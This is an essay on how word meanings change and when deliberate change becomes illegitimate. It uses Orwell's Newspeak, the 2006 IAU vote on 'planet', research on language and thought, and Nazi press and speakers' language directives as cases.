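# Newspeak, Nazi and Soviet Language Control, and What They Show About Illegitimate Changes of Meaning

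## How word meanings change and when a change may be illegitimate

Newspeak is the official language of the fictional state in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). The ruling party designs it to make disloyal thoughts hard to put into words. The name now also refers to official attempts to control people through their vocabulary. Discussions of such attempts usually compare Newspeak with two real cases: Nazi Germany between 1933 and 1945, and the Soviet Union, especially under Joseph Stalin.

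Few people now defend what those governments did to language, but explaining what was wrong with it is harder, because meanings drift all the time without anybody's permission, and scientists, doctors, judges and campaigners also change them on purpose, often with good results. Both are cases of concept change, which is a change in what people pick out, infer or approve when they use a word, whether or not the word stays the same.

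### The parts of a meaning

The word "medicine" has a sound and a spelling. It applies to aspirin, insulin and cough syrup, but not to chocolate. Once people accept that something is medicine, they draw conclusions about it, for instance that it treats an illness and that there is a correct dose. The word also carries approval. To call a tonic medicine is to recommend it to the sick, which is why people who sell worthless tonics like to use the word.

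Any of these can change while the others stay the same. A law could require everyone to say "remedy" instead and change nothing else. It could also keep the word and change the list of substances, and a casual reader of labels and newspapers would see no difference.

The philosopher Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, treats a meaning of this sort as a set of social rules for using a word. Entry rules determine when speakers may apply the word, other rules connect it with other words, and exit rules determine which actions and attitudes follow from applying it. In Thomasson's example, "fish" once applied to anything that swam and lived in water. Biologists restricted it to, roughly, cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates with gills, which let them draw conclusions about how a fish breathes and reproduces that the old meaning did not support.

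*What's In a Name?*, by Meixner, describes the same events differently. It holds that concepts are abstract things that cannot change, so a word loses one meaning and gains another. The difference matters little here, because on either description people stopped counting whales as fish. Thomasson attributes to Herman Cappelen the view that a word's meaning depends on a tangle of past uses, introductions and sources of information that nobody could survey, so nobody can control it. If that were right, a dictatorship might control what people said without reliably controlling what their words meant. Thomasson answers that meanings are rules, that they change in the way other social rules do, and that research on social rules gives some idea of how to change them.

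That research makes it harder to say what was wrong with Nazi or Soviet practice, because every language involves some enforcement, even in free countries. On the account Thomasson borrows from Cristina Bicchieri and Hugo Mercier, a social rule depends on people expecting that others will follow it, and that others think they should follow it too and may punish them if they don't. Someone who calls chocolate medicine, for example, will be corrected or laughed at.

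### Deference

Most people who use the word "medicine" could not tell an aspirin tablet from a well-made fake and rely on pharmacists to do so. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called this arrangement the division of linguistic labor. Putnam admitted being unable to tell an elm from a beech, but the word "elm" still applied to elms when Putnam used it, because other speakers could tell the trees apart. Similarly, only a few of the many people who wear gold rings need to know how to test one.

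Tyler Burge took the idea further with a thought experiment about arthritis. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Bert believes he has arthritis in his thigh, and his doctor corrects him because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Ernie matches Bert in body and behavior but grew up in a community where "arthritis" also covers a disease of the muscles. Ernie's word has a different meaning from Bert's only because the people around him use it differently.

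Deference is the usual name for using a word with the intention that it mean what experts, officials or the community mean by it. It makes it possible to change what other people's words mean without contacting them. Suppose a health ministry replaces the people who train pharmacists, and the new textbooks drop a drug from the list of medicines. If a customer has always meant by "medicine" whatever pharmacists mean by it, her word no longer covers that drug. Nobody has argued with her, and she may not know that anything has changed. Dictionaries and schools can be used in the same way, because people consult them to find out what words mean.

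Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, think that this picture rests on a mistake. They point out that neither Putnam nor Burge mentioned deference in their famous papers. They also distinguish epistemic deference, which is believing what experts tell you about arthritis, from semantic deference, which is wanting your word "arthritis" to refer to whatever the experts use it to refer to. They think epistemic deference is sensible but deny that shared meaning requires semantic deference. A person who trusts gurus over doctors still talks about arthritis when he says "arthritis". It is also hard to say who the relevant experts would be. A leading specialist who speaks only Mandarin doesn't use the English word, and counting only the experts who use the word correctly presupposes the correct use that the experts were supposed to determine.

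If Cappelen and Deutsch are right, the customer's word may mean what it always did, and the ministry has only misled her about what the word applies to. That difference matters in theory but less in the shop, where she passes over the same bottle either way, so her case counts as concept change in the sense used here. Epistemic deference is enough for the ministry's purposes. Once a generation has learned the word only from the new textbooks, the common usage on which both of Burge's communities depend will have changed too.

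### Deliberate change and uptake

Philosophers use the term "conceptual engineering" for assessing concepts, revising them and trying to get people to use the revised versions. A standard example is biologists' redefinition of "fish". Another is "homophobic", which, according to Thomasson, the psychologist George Weinberg introduced in 1969. Weinberg combined "homosexual" with the Greek word for fear, which made the new word sound like a medical diagnosis. Its spread helped people to see hostility to homosexuals, instead of homosexuality, as the thing that needed a cure.

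Uptake is people's adoption of a proposed concept, and an official order does not guarantee it. United States law treats corporations as persons, but people don't do so in ordinary conversation. Thomasson's explanation is that the new sense was too far from the old one. Psychiatrists' official definition of "depression" also never displaced the everyday meaning, and people now say "clinical depression" to mark the difference. By contrast, "bipolar disorder" had no everyday meaning to displace.

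Within a profession, uptake of a new meaning can be nearly certain. Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, describe how medicine achieves this through a single International Classification of Diseases, which the World Health Organization publishes and revises, and through regimented training and admission, which keep doctors' usage in line. They think there are good reasons for this, since much depends on doctors understanding a term in the same way. The legal profession has similar ways of standardizing usage.

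### Five kinds of change

Removal takes a word, or one of its senses, out of use. If the word "medicine" disappeared from pharmacies, labels and dictionaries and nothing replaced it, people could still describe individual pills but would no longer have a quick way to refer to the whole class. Removal can also be kind, as when a community stops using a slur.

Narrowing makes a word apply to fewer things than it did. "Medicine" would narrow if it came to cover only drugs on a government list. Meixner's example is again "fish", which used to include whales.

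Stretching instead widens a word's meaning. "Medicine" might come to include the sedatives that guards give prisoners to keep them quiet. Stretching can be good too. Meixner observes that "complete human being" once left out slaves and even women, and the phrase has since widened to include them.

In revaluation, the approval or disapproval a word expresses changes, while the word may still apply to exactly the same things. "Medicine" would be revalued if people began to say it with contempt, as a name for what weaklings take. Groups that reclaim an insult are trying to revalue it in their own favor.

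Emptying is the hardest kind of change to recognize. The word keeps its force or prestige but loses any stable test for when it applies. For example, officials might call a powder medicine on Monday and say it isn't on Tuesday, though the powder hasn't changed and they give no reason anyone could check. Patients would still swallow whatever the officials called medicine, but no one could object that it wasn't medicine, because there would be no test for what counts.

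Several of these kinds of change are improvements in some cases, so the kind alone cannot make a change illegitimate. Meixner's rule of thumb, which counts against most of them, is that a new meaning should get a new word and the old word should keep its old meaning, because people need words to hold on to concepts. He makes an exception for "complete human being", because a separate label for the people newly included would have preserved the insult.

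### The vote on "planet"

In 2005 astronomers found Eris, a body beyond Pluto. Eris is slightly smaller across than Pluto but about 25 percent more massive, according to National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026). If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to see why Eris wasn't, and astronomers were finding more such bodies. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which names celestial objects, took up the question at its assembly in Prague in August 2006.

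*Pluto Demoted*, Space.com's report from the time, describes eight days of argument over four proposals. A committee of seven had first suggested a definition of "planet" that kept Pluto and would have added the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's moon Charon. Critics said this diluted the word, and members rewrote the definition. On 24 August they adopted the version now in force, which the IAU (2006) published with the results. It defines a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighborhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. The majority for the definition was so large that nobody counted the votes. A separate resolution making Pluto the prototype of a new class passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions.

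A small body of experts deliberately and openly narrowed the everyday word "planet", and could expect schools and publishers to defer to them. Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, called the vote "a farce" on the day. Over 300 planetary scientists signed a petition against it within five days (Pearson, 2026, *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*), and a 2018 paper found that planetary scientists were not using the definition. Twenty years after the vote, Stern was still arguing for a rival definition, under which any body round from its own gravity and too small to be a star is a planet. The Solar System would then have more than 100 planets, including the Moon. The head of NASA wants Pluto reinstated, but the IAU shows no sign of reopening the matter, and the dissenters continue to disregard its definition.

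So a change of meaning is not illegitimate just because it is deliberate, or because experts made it, at least when people remain free to ignore the experts. Stern objected that the planet vote involved too little consultation. Only 424 of some 10,000 astronomers took part, by Space.com's figure, and Owen Gingerich, who had chaired the original committee, could not vote because he was at home in Boston. These complaints are fair, but the critics could make them in public and organize against the result.

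Stern also complained that the definition gives silly answers. If the Earth were moved to the outer Solar System, where there is far more space to clear, he said, it would stop being a planet. That is an objection to the result, whereas the low turnout is an objection to the process, and either could hold without the other. A fair vote may produce a useless definition, and a ministry that wiped out a vicious slur by jailing everyone who used it would have reached a good result by a bad process. Marques's *Amelioration v. Perversion* warns that people who revise meanings with declared good intentions may still pervert them. Similarly, a bad new meaning does not show that anybody imposed it.

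### Seven marks to test

Writers on Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union often call both states totalitarian. Here the word means that a single party claimed authority over all of life, including thought, and backed the claim with propaganda, censorship and police. Some historians think the label captures what the two states had in common. Others object that it lumps together regimes with very different aims, or that it describes what the rulers wanted rather than what they achieved, since ordinary people dodged or ignored much of what the state demanded. Calling a state totalitarian therefore leaves open how far people followed its orders about words.

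The table lists seven features that might explain what was wrong with these states' treatment of words. A feature is not necessary to the wrong if clear cases of abuse lack it, and it is not sufficient if acceptable changes have it. For each feature, the last column gives an initial reason to doubt that it is sufficient.

| Mark | Definition | An acceptable change that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
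| 1. Monopoly of channels | One party controls nearly all the places where people meet and learn words. | Doctors learn the names of diseases from one official classification. |
| 2. Suppression of alternatives | Those in control remove rival words, rival meanings or their defenders, and do not argue against them. | A newspaper's style guide bans a slur. |
| 3. Punishment for deviation | Speakers who keep the old usage pay a penalty. | A biology teacher takes off a mark for calling a whale a fish. |
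| 4. Concealment | Someone hides the change, its author or its purpose from those who are to adopt it. | Reformers leave an argument implicit so that listeners will not feel manipulated, a tactic Thomasson takes from Bicchieri and Mercier. |
| 5. Lack of accountability | Those affected cannot contest the change or remove whoever makes it. | Nobody can dismiss the teenagers who set the slang of a school. |
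| 6. Self-serving change | The new meaning shields its author from the judgement that the old one allowed. | People who reclaim an insult escape the contempt it expressed. |
| 7. Emptying of terms | A word keeps its force or prestige but loses any stable test for when it applies. | "Actually" has turned from a claim about fact into a marker of tone. |

The first five marks concern the process of change, and the seventh concerns its result. The sixth concerns both, because applying it requires knowing what the new meaning excuses and who introduced it. For example, a ministry would fit the sixth mark if it handed out useless powders and then redefined "medicine" as "whatever the ministry hands out".

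Some of the resemblances in the last column may be superficial. Losing a mark in biology is a much milder penalty than a prison sentence, and a doctor who must use the official classification at work can still talk about illness however he likes at home. If so, whether a change is illegitimate may depend on how severe its features are and how much of life they reach, or on which features occur together.

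## Newspeak in Orwell's Nineteen Eighty-Four

The novel takes place in Oceania, a superstate where a single Party rules in the name of a figurehead, Big Brother. About 15 percent of the population belong to the Party. The rest are the "proles", whose opinions the rulers don't care about. Winston Smith, a minor Party member who falsifies old records for a living, comes to hate the Party, and the Thought Police catch him. The characters mostly speak ordinary English. Orwell's *The Principles of Newspeak* (1949), an appendix written as a scholarly essay, describes the official language in full.

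In 1984, nobody yet spoke only Newspeak. Specialists could write newspaper editorials in it, and Party members used more of its words each year. The Party expected it to replace standard English, or "Oldspeak", by about 2050. It set the date that late to give translators time to rewrite Shakespeare, Milton, Dickens and other writers, as well as many technical manuals. The Party would then destroy the originals.

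### The three vocabularies

The A vocabulary contained the words for everyday business such as eating, working and gardening. Nearly all were existing English words, such as "dog", "tree" and "sugar", but the vocabulary was far smaller than that of ordinary English, and each word had one rigid meaning. Nobody could have used it to discuss politics or philosophy.

Newspeak's grammar helped keep its vocabulary small. Any word could serve as a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, so "think" replaced "thought", and "knife", used as a verb, replaced "cut". Adding "-ful" made an adjective and "-wise" an adverb, so "speedful" meant rapid and "speedwise" meant quickly. The prefix "un-" made opposites, while "plus-" and "doubleplus-" made a word stronger. "Ungood", "plusgood" and "doubleplusgood" could therefore replace "bad", "excellent" and "splendid". Verbs and plurals became regular, as in "stealed",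 "thinked", "mans" and "oxes". These changes are not sinister in themselves, since regular verbs would be easier for children and foreigners to learn, and "ungood" can express disapproval about as well as "bad" can.

The B vocabulary consisted of compound words that the Party built for political purposes, to impose an attitude on whoever used them. "Goodthink" meant orthodoxy or, as a verb, to think in an orthodox way. Some B words were euphemisms, such as "joycamp" for a forced-labor camp and "Minipax" for the Ministry of Peace, which ran the war. Others were frank and contemptuous, such as "prolefeed" for the rubbishy entertainment and false news that the Party gave the masses.

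A few B words existed mainly to get rid of other words. The compilers stretched "crimethink" to cover every word connected with liberty and equality, and "oldthink" to cover every word connected with objectivity and rationalism. They could then drop "justice", "democracy" and countless others. Orwell compares the resulting outlook with that of an ancient Hebrew who knew that other nations worshipped false gods and did not need to know the gods' names. A Party member could recognize an idea as crimethink but would have no words for examining the idea or why anybody had ever believed it.

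Orwell also explains that abbreviations let people speak with less thought. "Communist International" calls up barricades, red flags and Karl Marx, so a speaker lingers over it for a moment, while "Comintern" suggests only an organization and a doctrine, and people can say it almost without thinking. The Party wanted people to talk this way about all political subjects. Most B words had two or three syllables, with equal stress on the first and the last, and they encouraged a fast, monotonous gabble. The Newspeak word for talking this way was "duckspeak", meaning to quack like a duck, and it was a compliment when applied to an orthodox speaker.

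The C vocabulary held technical terms. Each specialist had a list for their own field and knew few words from the others. Newspeak no longer had a word for science as a general way of thinking, because "Ingsoc", the name of the Party's doctrine, supposedly covered anything such a word could mean.

### "Free", "equal" and the Declaration of Independence

Newspeak speakers can still use "free" for the absence of something unwanted, as in "This dog is free from lice", but not to mean politically or intellectually free. Every Newspeak sentence containing "free" is also good English, so a reader who saw only those sentences would have no reason to think that a meaning was missing.

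Newspeak narrows "equal" in the same way. In Oldspeak, "All men are equal" could mean that nobody is born with a right to rule others, or that the law should treat everyone alike. The Newspeak version, "All mans are equal", is grammatical, but "equal" has kept only the sense that applies to measurements. The sentence therefore means that all people have the same size, weight or strength, which is obviously false. Orwell compares it to saying in English that all men have red hair. A rebel who shouted the Newspeak sentence in the street would merely sound confused. Even listeners with the same grievance couldn't agree with the rebel, because they wouldn't know that the sentence was about their grievance.

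Orwell then considers the passage in the Declaration of Independence that begins with the equality of all men and ends with the people's right to abolish a destructive government. Nobody could translate it into Newspeak and keep the sense. The closest rendering would be the single word "crimethink", which condemns the passage without conveying its content. A full-length translation would have to change the ideas as well, turning Jefferson's words into praise of absolute government. In some ways that would be worse than losing the text, since the original's reputation could then lend weight to the opposite view. The Party planned to use Shakespeare and Milton in the same way, because it wanted to keep their prestige.

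People could still express crude heresies such as "Big Brother is ungood", but they couldn't argue for them because the necessary words would no longer exist.

### Newspeak and doublethink

Newspeak works in nearly the opposite way to doublethink, another of the novel's inventions, though many people confuse the two. *Newspeak as a Manual for Translation* points out that the popular term "doublespeak" blends their names.

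Orwell defines doublethink as the power of holding two contradictory beliefs at once and accepting both. Party members learn it as a mental discipline, along with "crimestop", the habit of stopping short before a dangerous thought, and "blackwhite", the ability to believe that black is white when the Party requires it. In the canteen scene, a broadcast reports that people have been thanking Big Brother for raising the chocolate ration to twenty grams a week, although the authorities had announced a reduction to twenty grams only the day before. Winston's neighbor Parsons believes the broadcast because he is stupid. Syme, a clever philologist who is helping to compile the Newspeak dictionary, also believes it, but only by using doublethink.

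Doublethink requires a Party intellectual to know which memory is inconvenient, alter it, and then forget having done so. Newspeak is meant for people who have no such memories to forget. Syme tells Winston that avoiding disloyal thoughts still takes self-discipline, but that the finished language will make even that unnecessary. The Party's slogan "Freedom is slavery" belongs with doublethink, though people often quote it as Newspeak, because it makes sense only to those who still know what freedom is. Syme expects the slogan to disappear along with the concept.

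The critic William Empson, a colleague of Orwell's at the BBC, thought slogans such as "War is peace" seriously challenged his own account of how words work. Collini (2020), in *When George met Bill*, finds an answer in Empson's own analyses, arguing that even extreme propaganda can persuade people only if it keeps to the way words carry meaning. "War is peace" works only if "peace" still names something people want. If that is right, a finished Newspeak would deprive the Party of some of its best propaganda, although by then the Party might have little need to persuade anyone.

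### Where Orwell found the material

Orwell worked as a talks producer in the BBC's Indian Section from August 1941 to November 1943. There he took an interest in Basic English, an 850-word version of English that the linguist C. K. Ogden had published in 1930 as a second language for the world. Moore (2022), in *orwell newspeak esperanto*, quotes letters in which Orwell hoped that Basic would help Indians and Chinese who had no common language, and planned to broadcast lessons in it. Winston Churchill set up a cabinet committee on Basic in 1943. Franklin Roosevelt was more doubtful, and wondered how history would have gone if Churchill could have offered the British only "blood, work, eye-water, and face-water".

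Basic English has a tiny vocabulary, as Newspeak does, but the opposite aim. In a passage quoted in *Orwellian linguistics*, Ogden hoped it would help people escape the power words have over them. Orwell saw the same merit in it, writing in a 1944 newspaper column that any meaningless statement made in Basic is obviously meaningless. Learners of Basic also kept their own languages and could go on to learn full English. So a small vocabulary alone can't be what is wrong with Newspeak.

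The editor W. J. West traced Newspeak to pressure from the Ministry of Information, which Orwell called "Miniform". On West's account, as the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell* reports it, the ministry wanted to impose Basic on all broadcasts. Orwell's letters are hard to reconcile with this, since he told Ogden that he had met "great resistance" at the BBC to broadcasting anything about Basic. Moore suggests Esperanto as a further source. Esperanto forms many opposites with a prefix, as in "bona" (good) and "malbona" (bad), much as Newspeak forms "ungood". Orwell's aunt also lived in Paris with a leading Esperantist, but the evidence that Esperanto influenced Newspeak is circumstantial.

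Orwell had real precedents for Newspeak's abbreviations. *The Principles of Newspeak* lists "Nazi", "Gestapo", "Comintern", "Inprecorr" and "Agitprop" as examples from the early twentieth century. Orwell thought political organizations had begun shortening names more or less by instinct, and he imagined a Party that did it on purpose.

Orwell's *Politics and the English Language* (1946) contains many of the novel's ideas about political speech. He writes that officials call the bombing of villages "pacification" because such phrases name things without calling up a picture of them. He also describes a tired party speaker repeating stock phrases while the light turns his spectacles into blank discs. Much the same figure appears in the novel's canteen scene, quacking at the next table. Orwell also guesses that German, Russian and Italian have deteriorated under dictatorship, but admits he doesn't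 know enough to check.

In the essay, however, Orwell objects to vague words, whereas the words of Newspeak are too exact. According to the essay, "fascism" has come to mean little more than "something not desirable", and defenders of every kind of government claim the word "democracy" and resist any attempt to define it. Orwell also advises writers to cut every word they can, and the Party's dictionary compilers also cut as many as they can. But Orwell wanted writers to settle their meaning first and then choose among words, whereas the compilers want to remove that choice.

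In *Orwell as linguist*, the linguist Crystal (2016) rejects the essay's claim that English as a whole was in decline, and also rejects its rules for good writing. He points out that Orwell tells writers to avoid the passive but uses it in every paragraph but one. Crystal does accept the essay's criticism of political euphemism. Orwell did not object to people getting rid of expressions on purpose, and he was pleased that a few journalists had jeered "explore every avenue" out of use. Nobody lost a thought when that phrase disappeared, and anyone who liked it could have kept using it.

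### Does a missing word make a thought impossible?

Orwell qualifies the central claim about Newspeak, that it would make heretical thoughts unthinkable, with the words "at least so far as thought is dependent on words". The linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued in the 1920s and 1930s that language shapes how its speakers understand the world. *Newspeak as a Manual for Translation* distinguishes a strong reading of that idea, that depriving people of their usual words would be enough to control their thinking, from a weaker one that allows exceptions. In the 1946 essay Orwell held that people think of concrete objects without words, and use words from the start only when a subject is abstract. If so, Newspeak should do more harm to an abstract idea such as equality than to the idea of a concrete thing such as a dog.

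Some of the best-known evidence comes from the Pirahã, a people of a few hundred in the Brazilian Amazon. Peter Gordon, in *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), reported that their language had words only for roughly one, roughly two and many. He laid out small objects such as batteries and asked seven adults to put down the same number of their own. They did well with two or three objects, but became less accurate as the number rose toward ten. Gordon concluded that people without number words can't reliably grasp exact quantities above about three.

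Michael Frank and colleagues revisited the question and reached a milder conclusion in *Number as a Cognitive Technology* (2008). They found that Pirahã has no exact number words, not even for "one". Yet their fourteen participants could match lines of up to ten spools of thread almost perfectly as long as the spools stayed in view. They made mistakes when the researchers hid the spools or dropped them into a can. On this account, number words help people remember and compare quantities, but people can recognize an exact match without them.

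Caleb Everett and Keren Madora then tested people in another Pirahã village. In *Quantity Recognition Among Speakers of an Anumeric Language* (2012), they reported that people made errors with quantities above three even when all the objects were in view. Madora had earlier taught some invented number words in the village where Frank's team worked, which might explain the better scores there. If so, number words matter more than Frank's team thought, but the lack of them is also easier to remedy. Either way, the evidence doesn't separate the effects of words from those of habit very well, because the Pirahã traditionally had little use for counting.

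Color is a cleaner test, since everybody sees colors. Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers must choose between "goluboy" for lighter blues and "siniy" for darker ones. For *Russian Blues Reveal Effects of Language on Color Discrimination* (2007), Jonathan Winawer and colleagues showed 26 Russian speakers and 24 English speakers three blue squares at a time and asked which of the lower two matched the one on top. The Russian speakers were on average 124 milliseconds faster when the wrong square belonged to the other Russian category than when it belonged to the same one. This advantage disappeared when they had to silently rehearse a string of digits, but not when they had to remember a visual pattern, so they were probably using the words during the task. English speakers showed no such advantage but could still tell the blues apart, so the effect is much weaker than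 making a thought unthinkable, which is Newspeak's aim.

A study of deaf people in Nicaragua is closer to the case of political equality than the studies of numbers and shades of blue, because it concerns mental states, which nobody can see. Deaf pupils there began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s, and its first users had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas gave signers picture stories in which a character holds a mistaken belief, for instance about where a toy is. As adults, the first users did worse than younger signers, who had learned a richer version of the language. Two years later the first users had learned more such signs, and their results had improved. The groups were small, and growing up with little language differs from growing up without a particular word.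 Still, the study is the strongest support here for Orwell's idea, and it also suggests that adults can catch up.

The psychologist Steven Pinker used Newspeak as a main example in *The Language Instinct* (1994), and thought it would fail. Pinker argues that people think in an inner medium richer than any spoken language, which is how we can notice that a sentence we wrote isn't what we meant. So people could have the idea of freedom without a name for it. People also have far more ideas than words and constantly stretch old words to fit new ideas, so the senses Newspeak removed might come back. Someone who can say that a dog is free from lice can say that a room is free from police microphones, and can keep extending the word. Children also don't simply copy the language they hear. Where adults have spoken a makeshift mixture of languages, children have turned it into a full language with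 its own grammar, and Pinker expects they would do the same to Newspeak, perhaps within one generation.

The best reply to Pinker is that the Party is counting on children who grow up with Newspeak. Adults who lose a word still remember what it meant, but *The Principles of Newspeak* is about people who never learned it. Orwell compares them to someone who has never heard of chess and so doesn't know that "queen" and "rook" have second meanings. Pinker's evidence about children concerns grammar, which they seem to build for themselves even from limited speech. The idea of political equality took centuries of argument, much of it written down, and there is less reason to think that a child would rebuild it alone. A child might well resent a bully in uniform, and may even feel that nobody should have such power. But turning that feeling into a principle that other people could discuss and defend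 would take many conversations of a kind that is dangerous in Oceania.

This reply supports only part of the claim. A person who has never heard of chess can learn it in an afternoon, so the comparison shows ignorance, not an inability to think. The reply also makes Newspeak depend on everything else the Party does, from destroying books to listening in on private conversations. When Orwell explains the word "free", he even reverses cause and effect, writing that the political sense had no name because freedom no longer existed as a concept. The plan also leaves out the proles, 85 percent of the population, who would go on speaking something like Oldspeak. Syme can only answer that they "are not human beings". On the evidence, losing a word can make an idea slower to use, harder to remember and harder to pass on. That would hurt an opposition, but it would not come close to making disloyal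 thoughts impossible.

### The marks that Newspeak shows

Orwell invented Newspeak, so the novel can't show that the method would work, for example that later generations would forget the old meaning of "equal". The appendix describes Newspeak in the past tense and in ordinary English, which some readers, including the novelist Margaret Atwood, take as a hint that the Party eventually fell. The novel does offer a clear standard. Real governments act from mixed motives and carry out their plans badly, and historians often can't tell what an official wanted a word to do. Orwell states the purpose, method and intended result of Newspeak, so readers can ask what would be wrong with the result if the plan succeeded.

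Newspeak has several of the seven marks in an extreme form. The Party has a monopoly of channels, since it keeps anyone important enough to watch under police surveillance, surrounds them with official propaganda, and closes every other source. It suppresses alternatives by deleting words and destroying the books that contain them. Nobody can hold the Party to account, because Oceania has no law and the Party counts as infallible and chooses its own successors. The change is also self-serving, because people who have lost the political sense of "equal" can't accuse their rulers of denying them equality.

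The Thought Police kill people for disloyalty, but using Oldspeak is still normal. As Crystal notes, Winston's lover Julia avoids Newspeak words unless they have passed into everyday use, and Syme is only sad when he notices that Winston still thinks in Oldspeak. The Party uses terror to protect the project while it is under way. Once everyone in the Party had grown up with Newspeak, nobody would be left to punish for keeping the old meanings, but that would not make the change more acceptable. Punishment may therefore be a common way to impose a meaning but not a necessary part of what makes imposing it wrong.

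Whether Newspeak's purpose is concealed also depends on the date. Over lunch, Syme openly tells Winston that the aim is to narrow the range of thought. Winston suspects that the Party will kill Syme for speaking so plainly, but the people working on Newspeak know its purpose. It will be hidden from people not yet born, who will have no surviving evidence that "equal" ever meant anything else.

Emptying, in which a word loses any stable test for its use, describes Newspeak least well. "Free" keeps a clear test because it survives only in statements such as "This dog is free from lice," which anyone can check. The Party deletes "democracy," whereas the politicians in Orwell's "Politics and the English Language" keep the word and refuse to define it. Only some Newspeak words of praise and blame are emptied. "Goodthink" is whatever the Party believes at the moment, so when Oceania's enemy changes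 from Eurasia to Eastasia, the belief that Oceania is at war with Eurasia changes from goodthink to crimethink.

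## Nazi orders on words for the press and party speakers

The Nazi government issued short orders about a few words at a time and changed them when its needs changed, whereas Orwell's Party designed a new language. Germans called such an order a *Sprachregelung*, or language directive. Officials used these directives to tell journalists or party speakers which words to use, avoid or reserve for a given subject. They often added their reasons, so in many cases we know what effect they wanted a word to have.

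### How the orders reached journalists

Germany had more than 4,700 newspapers when Hitler took power in 1933, and the Nazi Party controlled fewer than 3 percent of them, according to *Writing the News* by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM). The government closed the papers of the parties it outlawed and often gave their printing plants to the Nazi Party. It could control the rest without owning them by controlling their writers.

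On 15 March 1933 Joseph Goebbels, the new propaganda minister, told reporters that the government's daily press conference would now give them instructions as well as information. In the version that SwissEduc's *Nazi Propaganda* reprints for schools, he said he wanted mutual trust, not constant bans. He added that reporters need not worry about showing bias, since nothing in the world was unbiased.

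The Editors' Law of 4 October 1933 made journalism a public task regulated by the state and gave Goebbels power over reporters. Editors had to be German citizens of "Aryan" descent, which excluded Jews, and could not be married to a "non-Aryan". They had to join a national association, whose head Goebbels appointed, and keep out of their papers anything likely to weaken the country, its defense, its culture or the "community will" of its people. Goebbels could strike an editor off the professional roster for urgent reasons of public good, and anyone who worked as an editor without being on the roster faced a fine or up to a year in prison.

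One clause mainly moved control over editors' opinions from the owner to the state, though it looks like a protection for journalists. A publisher could dismiss an editor for his opinions only if they conflicted with agreed guidelines or with his public duties, which the state defined. Disputes went to a press court, whose judges Goebbels also appointed. Time's *Foreign News* reported in 1933 that Goebbels claimed for the state an "absolute right" to supervise the formation of public opinion.

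Under the *Law on Editors* (1933), only people with a license could call themselves *Schriftleiter*, the new official word for an editor. The Nazis chose this word because it sounded more German, as the Arolsen Archives explain in *Nazi Germany's Schriftleitergesetz*.

Many of the instructions at the press conference dealt with what papers covered and how prominently, rather than with vocabulary. In April 1935 the ministry asked editors to stop printing photographs of ministers at dinner behind rows of bottles. On 10 November 1938, the morning after Nazis burned synagogues and attacked Jews all over Germany, an official allowed papers to mention broken windows and burning synagogues, but without photographs or front-page headlines. On 23 May 1938 officials told the press to emphasize any incidents in Czechoslovakia, and five days later they told it to play them down.

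We know about these orders largely because some journalists kept them. *Publizistik im Dritten Reich* (Hagemann, 1948) drew on more than 50,000 press-conference instructions from 1935 to 1943, or more than fifteen a day. The Berlin office of the newspaper *Frankfurter Zeitung* had collected them, and Fritz Sänger, who had worked there, made them available.

The government added more channels for instructing the press just before and early in the war. The *Zeitschriften-Dienst* ("Magazine Service"), a confidential weekly newsletter for magazine editors, began in 1939, and editors were supposed to keep it locked away. According to *Nazi-Deutsch* (Doerr 2002), the ministry held two briefings a day from 1940 and used them to release the Reich press chief's "daily word" (*Tagesparole*). By mid-1941 Nazi papers accounted for more than 80 percent of newspaper circulation.

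### The speakers' guidelines of January 1942

The party also relied on thousands of local meetings, and sent its speakers regular advice on what to tell people. When the issue of 4 January 1942 came out, the army was stuck in the Russian winter, three months after German propaganda had announced the defeat of the Soviet Union. The party also expected to cut the weekly bread ration by 250 grams in February. The German Propaganda Archive's *Guidelines on the War, Cuts in Food Rations, and Language Choice* (1942) contains the full text in English. Its last part lists words that speakers had to avoid or use differently. The party wanted to stop enemies from building slogans on expressions already in common use, and to reserve certain terms for "actual accomplishments".

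The orders narrowed the use of "sacrifice." Speakers were to use it for what soldiers did and only very rarely for anything at home. They were to stop using it for shortages, gifts to the troops and donations to the Winter Relief, the regime's charity drive, because soldiers risked their lives every hour in terrible cold, while civilians merely went without things.

The new usage honored the soldiers, and most people would agree that eating less bread is not like dying. But it also made civilians' losses sound smaller just as the party was about to increase them. Someone who has only put up with a "restriction" has less to complain about than someone who has made a "sacrifice," who can expect thanks and may ask whether it was worth it. The same guidelines call every complaint about the cuts disloyalty to the army.

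The guidelines also narrowed "party" to mean only the Nazi Party. Speakers could no longer call the Soviet Communists a party or their offices "party buildings". According to the guidelines, only Nazi Germany has buildings that serve the community, whereas the Soviets have "fortresses" built by slaves. Inside Germany the narrow sense already matched the facts, because the government had outlawed every other party. As with "free" in Newspeak, the word lost a sense after the thing it described had disappeared. A German who learned only the new sense would find it hard to ask why there was just one party, because "party" would work almost like a proper name.

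The guidelines remove the word "partisan" altogether. The Soviet government used it for the civilians and stranded soldiers who were fighting the Germans behind the front. The Nazi Party objected that the word suggested a whole people heroically defending itself. It also argued that international law made any civilian who joined the fighting a criminal. Speakers were to refer only to "Bolshevist criminal rabble", "snipers" and "murder bands".

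The party replaced approval with disgust, as in revaluation, but without revaluing the word "partisan" itself. It evidently doubted that it could make "partisan" sound bad, so it banned the word and used others to attach the disgust to the fighters. Calling them a criminal rabble also makes it hard to ask whether they are criminals, a question that "partisan" leaves open.

The ban on "Red", as in "Red Army", is the closest these orders come to an admission that old meanings were hard to change. Hitler himself ordered the ban, and speakers were to use "Bolshevists" and "Soviets" instead. Before 1933 many Germans had belonged to "Red" organizations, most of them out of idealism, according to the guidelines, and the word might remind them of that time. Many were now soldiers or workers whom the regime needed. The regime had controlled the press for almost nine years, but its own propagandists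 still expected "Red" to bring back fond memories for some people.

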